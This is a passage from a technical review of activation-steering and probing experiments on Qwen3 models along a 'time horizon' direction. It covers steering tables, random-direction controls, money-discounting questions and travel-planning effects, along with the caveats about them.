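A narrower version of patching would test the probe direction itself. If h is an activation in the corrupted run and h′ the corresponding one in the clean run, a researcher could apply

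h ← h + (u · (h′ − h)) u

This changes only the activation's component along u. If it recovered most of the difference in y, most of the effect would pass through the direction the probe reads. Neither Qwen3 study reports this experiment.

### Steering the 4B model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested the direction by steering. They took one vector from layer 26, where their probe was most accurate, and added multiples of it at layers 19 to 27. Their score S is the average log-probability of the long-term answers minus that of the short-term answers, so S rises as the long-term answers become more likely relative to the short-term ones. Without steering, S was 0.17.

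| Layer | S at strength 20 | S at strength 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.39 |
| 23 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 26 | 0.40 | Not tested |
| 27 | 0.35 | Not tested |

The best result was 1.39, an increase of 1.22, at layer 22 with a strength of 50. Because S is a difference between logarithms, this increase corresponds to an odds ratio of e^1.22, or about 3.4. If the two answers to a typical question were the only possibilities, the probability of the long-term one would rise from about 54% to 80%. The average does not show how many choices would change, since the same increase could come from large shifts on a few questions or small shifts on many.

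This test used only positive strengths. The evidence that steering also works toward the short term comes from 13 open-ended prompts, such as a request for advice on an organizational challenge. On Claude's scale from −10 to +10, the response to that request scored 2 without steering, 6 at a strength of +50 and −3 at −50. Across all 13 prompts, steering at layer 19 changed the average score by +2.3 at +50 and by −5.7 at −50. At layer 26, the changes were +1.0 and −0.1.

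At layers 19 to 22, steering toward the short term produced shifts at least as large as steering toward the long term at every strength Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested. They say steering toward the long term gave the cleaner shifts, perhaps because the model starts out closer to the long-term end. In pilot runs at a strength of 60, the text became incoherent.

### The best layers for reading and steering

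Steering works best at layers 19 to 22, although the probe works best at layer 26. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that these layers have different functions. Later layers may put the concept into a clear, readable form, while a change at the middle layers may still be able to redirect the computation. They add that layers 19 to 22 are close to the attention layers that mattered in patching.

This fits the weak effect at layer 26, because a vector added there can't affect attention at layer 24. But it doesn't explain the drop at layer 23, which comes before layer 24.

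The size of the activations might explain part of the drop. In the 32B model, the average activation length rises from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48. If activations in the 4B model also grow from layer to layer, adding the same vector makes a smaller relative change at layer 26 than at layer 22. Comparing the layers at strengths set as a percentage of activation length would show whether the earlier layers still have an advantage.

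The evidence for a best layer is also mixed. At a strength of 20, steering at layer 22 scored clearly higher than steering at layer 26 (0.68 versus 0.40). But layer 19, the earliest tested, did as well as any at that strength, so earlier layers might do better. The probe's accuracy at layer 26 was hardly distinguishable from its accuracy a few layers earlier.

In the 32B model, the order is reversed. The difference-in-means probe was most accurate on explicit questions at layer 24, but steering changed choices most at layer 44. The two studies used different steering procedures, since Mráz and Shenk computed a separate direction for each layer. Even so, the results don't justify concluding that probes for time horizon generally work best at later layers than steering does. They do suggest that the layer with the most accurate probe need not be the best one for steering.

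Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the incoherent text at a steering strength of 60 to the curved arrangement of time horizons in their plots. A straight push stays close to a curve over short distances but eventually leaves it. This explanation is plausible, but a very large push in any direction would probably damage the text, so the incoherence isn't evidence for a curve. They also don't report steering with a random direction of the same length for comparison.

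### Steering the 32B model

Mráz and Shenk did make that comparison. They scaled the difference-in-means direction at layer l to a length of 1, written d̂ₗ, and applied

hₗ ← hₗ + α · d̂ₗ

at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. The strength α ranged from −128 to 128. Because d̂ₗ has a length of 1, α is also the length of the vector they added.

The model then read new questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer in random order, and chose one. At layer 44, steering had a large effect on the 100 explicit test questions:

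| Strength | Long-term choices, most likely token each time | Long-term choices, random sampling | Answers without a clear choice, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 33.7% | 40.6% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 76.8% | 74.3% | 6.6% |
| +128 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 12.2% |

The first two columns of percentages leave out answers in which the software could not identify a choice. These became more common with positive steering, which could bias the comparison. If, in the sampled runs, all the unclear answers at +128 were really short-term and all those at 0 were long-term, the share of long-term choices would be about 80% at +128 and 76% at 0, and the increase would almost disappear. That is an extreme assumption, and the fall at −128 is far too large to explain in this way.

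The difference between steering at +128 and −128 at layer 44 was 59.4 percentage points on the explicit questions and 36.5 on the 300 implicit questions. At the other six layers, the largest differences between positive and negative steering were 24 to 38 points on the explicit questions and 5 to 15 on the implicit ones. Layer 44 was chosen as the best of the seven layers on the same questions used to measure its effect, which could exaggerate its advantage. The advantage is large enough that this choice probably explains little of it.

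For comparison, Mráz and Shenk steered with a random direction at right angles to d̂ₗ at each layer. The largest shift from the unsteered percentage was 5.6 points on the explicit questions and 5.5 on the implicit ones, and the sign of α didn't consistently determine which way the choices moved. At layer 44, the difference-in-means direction shifted choices by 43.1 points toward the short term and 16.3 toward the long term. So a push of this size doesn't have the same effect in every direction.

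The comparison with random directions is less convincing at the layers where steering had the least effect. At layer 24, positive and negative steering differed by only 4.6 points on implicit questions, less than the largest shift a random direction produced from positive or negative steering alone. Most random directions also probably correspond to no recognizable concept, so they can't show whether a direction for urgency or abstraction would work equally well. A harder test would use directions for concepts like these, scaled to the same length.

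### Steering choices about money

The probe learned the direction from answers about subjects such as roadmaps, and the questions above resemble that training data. Mráz and Shenk's questions about taking one sum of money now or another later are a better test because they don't resemble it.

To summarise the answers, Mráz and Shenk estimated the indifference multiplier, which is how many times larger the later sum must be for the model to find both offers equally attractive. They tried multiples of 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100. For each delay, the multiplier m* follows from the share of answers qᵢ that choose the immediate sum at each multiple mᵢ:

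ln m* = Σ wᵢ · qᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the width of the band around ln mᵢ, with the boundaries halfway between neighbouring multiples on the logarithmic scale. (The formula needs no starting value because the smallest multiple is 1, whose logarithm is 0.)

Suppose the model always takes the immediate sum at multiples up to 2 and always waits at multiples of 5 or more. The weights up to 2 add up to about 1.15, so m* = e^1.15, or about 3.16. This is the geometric mean of 2 and 5, a reasonable guess at the point where the model switches. If the model never waits, m* is 100, the largest multiple tested.

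Steering at layer 40 changed the multiplier in the expected direction. The averages below are geometric means over the 12 delays:

| Strength | Average indifference multiplier | Answers favouring the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

With steering toward the short term, the model chose the later sum only when it was more than eight times as large as the immediate one, while with steering toward the long term, a premium of 12% was enough. The effect was greatest at long delays. At a delay of ten years and a steering strength of −128, every answer with a clear choice took the immediate sum, so the multiplier was capped at 100, and the true value could be higher. Mráz and Shenk report that this is more than 56 times the multiplier at +128. The median ratio across the 12 delays was 4.90.

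The multipliers are rough. No offer had a later sum between 10 and 100 times the immediate one, so the formula returns about 31.6 wherever in that range the model switches. But the share of answers that favour waiting, which doesn't depend on the formula, more than doubles between −128 and +128.

Random directions had less effect on these questions too, but the effect was not negligible. For the difference-in-means direction, the average multiplier at −128 was 4.55 to 14.46 times as large as at +128, depending on the layer. For random directions, the ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69. The ratio of 0.39 means that, for a random direction at one layer, the multiplier was about 2.6 times as large at +128 as at −128. The difference-in-means direction's effect at its weakest layer, a factor of 4.55, was less than twice as large as this.

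The results show that the direction affects more than the wording of plans, but not that it affects patience alone. The immediate sum always came first in the prompt, and the later sum was almost always larger, so a direction that made the model favour the second option or the larger number would also have produced more long-term answers. The earlier test randomised the order, which makes a preference for position less likely, but a preference for larger numbers remains possible. Presenting the sums in both orders, and including some later sums smaller than the immediate one, which even a patient agent would refuse to wait for, would test both explanations.

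Risk is another possibility, since Leng and Nguyen changed models' discount rates by steering with a direction for risk.

### Steering travel plans

Mráz and Shenk also tested whether the direction affects planning ability. They used 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model arranges transport, accommodation, meals and attractions for trips of several days. There were 20 requests for each combination of three difficulty levels and three trip lengths. They steered the model at layer 40.

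Few of the benchmark's measures could have shown a difference, because the unsteered model already delivered a plan for 96.7% of the requests, and almost none of its plans met all the requirements. Mráz and Shenk therefore used the share of individual common-sense checks that the plans passed.

Moderate steering toward the long term raised this share, and steering toward the short term lowered it. But the share was lower at +128 than with moderate long-term steering. Mráz and Shenk think that steering this strong probably made the text less coherent.

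The small improvement in travel planning at a few steering strengths is weak evidence that the direction is involved in planning. The researchers do not know which checks accounted for the improvement, and they report no comparison with a random direction for this task. The improvement could come from a change in style, such as longer answers that mention more details. Planning a week's travel also tests whether the model can keep track of many requirements, which differs from how it values a reward in ten years.

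### The limits of the steering experiments

The effects are clearest when the added vector is very large. At a strength of 128, the vector was 36% to 63% as long as an average activation in the experiment with short-term and long-term answers, and always less than 70% in the money experiment. At strengths up to 16, it was less than 8%. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that adding large vectors may change more than temporal preference, and that measuring the vectors' size does not show that the model's other abilities are intact.

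Comparing the steering strength with the distance between ordinary short-term and long-term activations would be more useful than comparing it with the length of a whole activation. If the two groups are 10 units apart along the direction, a strength of 5 moves an activation halfway from one group to the other. A strength of 128 moves it almost 13 times the full distance, which may be outside the range that ordinary text produces. Mráz and Shenk don't report this distance for their model, so it is hard to tell whether the strongest settings produce activations like those that occur without steering.

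The steering experiments used only the difference-in-means direction. Logistic regression was more accurate on both sets of questions, but its direction might steer better or worse. Comparing the two would show whether a probe's accuracy predicts how well its direction steers. The experiments also did not test whether an instruction to think long-term would change the answers as much as steering did. That comparison matters for controlling a model, because instructions are easier to use and less likely to damage the text. It matters less for establishing whether the direction affects choices, since an instruction and a steering vector could both change them.

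If the direction also carries urgency and abstraction, steering can't separate them from time horizon, because adding the vector changes all of them together.

### What steering shows about an unsteered model

Successful steering shows that a large enough change along the direction can change the model's choices. Differences along the direction may still not cause the choices the model makes without steering, and the probe's output may not predict those choices.

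Suppose activations have two entries and the model chooses the later reward whenever the second entry is above 5. In the probe's training data, short-term text has activations (0, 0) and long-term text has activations (10, 1). The difference-in-means direction, scaled to a length of 1, is about (0.995, 0.0995), so the probe's score depends almost entirely on the first entry.

Suppose that on money questions both entries vary independently between 0 and 10. The probe's score then barely predicts the choice, because the choice depends on the second entry, to which the probe gives almost no weight. Steering still works, because adding 128 times the direction raises the second entry by about 12.7, which makes the model always choose the later reward. Subtracting the same amount makes it always choose the sooner one.

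In this example, the direction can control the model but accounts for little of what the model does by itself. Removing the direction would show this, because it would change the second entry by at most about 1.1 and most choices would stay the same.

The direction found in Qwen3-32B probably has at least some connection with the model's choices, because its effects were mostly much larger than those of random directions and extended to questions unlike the training data. But neither Qwen3 study reports removing its direction, a test that Fadnavis and colleagues did run with their date probe.

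Mráz and Shenk's 768 money questions would suit this test. A researcher could record how far each activation lies along the direction without steering, and check whether this predicts the model's choice better than the amounts and the delay do. She could then replace each activation's position along the direction with the average over all the questions. Using the average instead of zero keeps the activations within their normal range. If the choices no longer depended on the delay but the model still preferred larger sums to smaller ones, the model would be relying largely on the direction to discount delayed sums. If hardly any choices changed, the model would not need the direction at that layer to make these choices, even if steering along it changes them.
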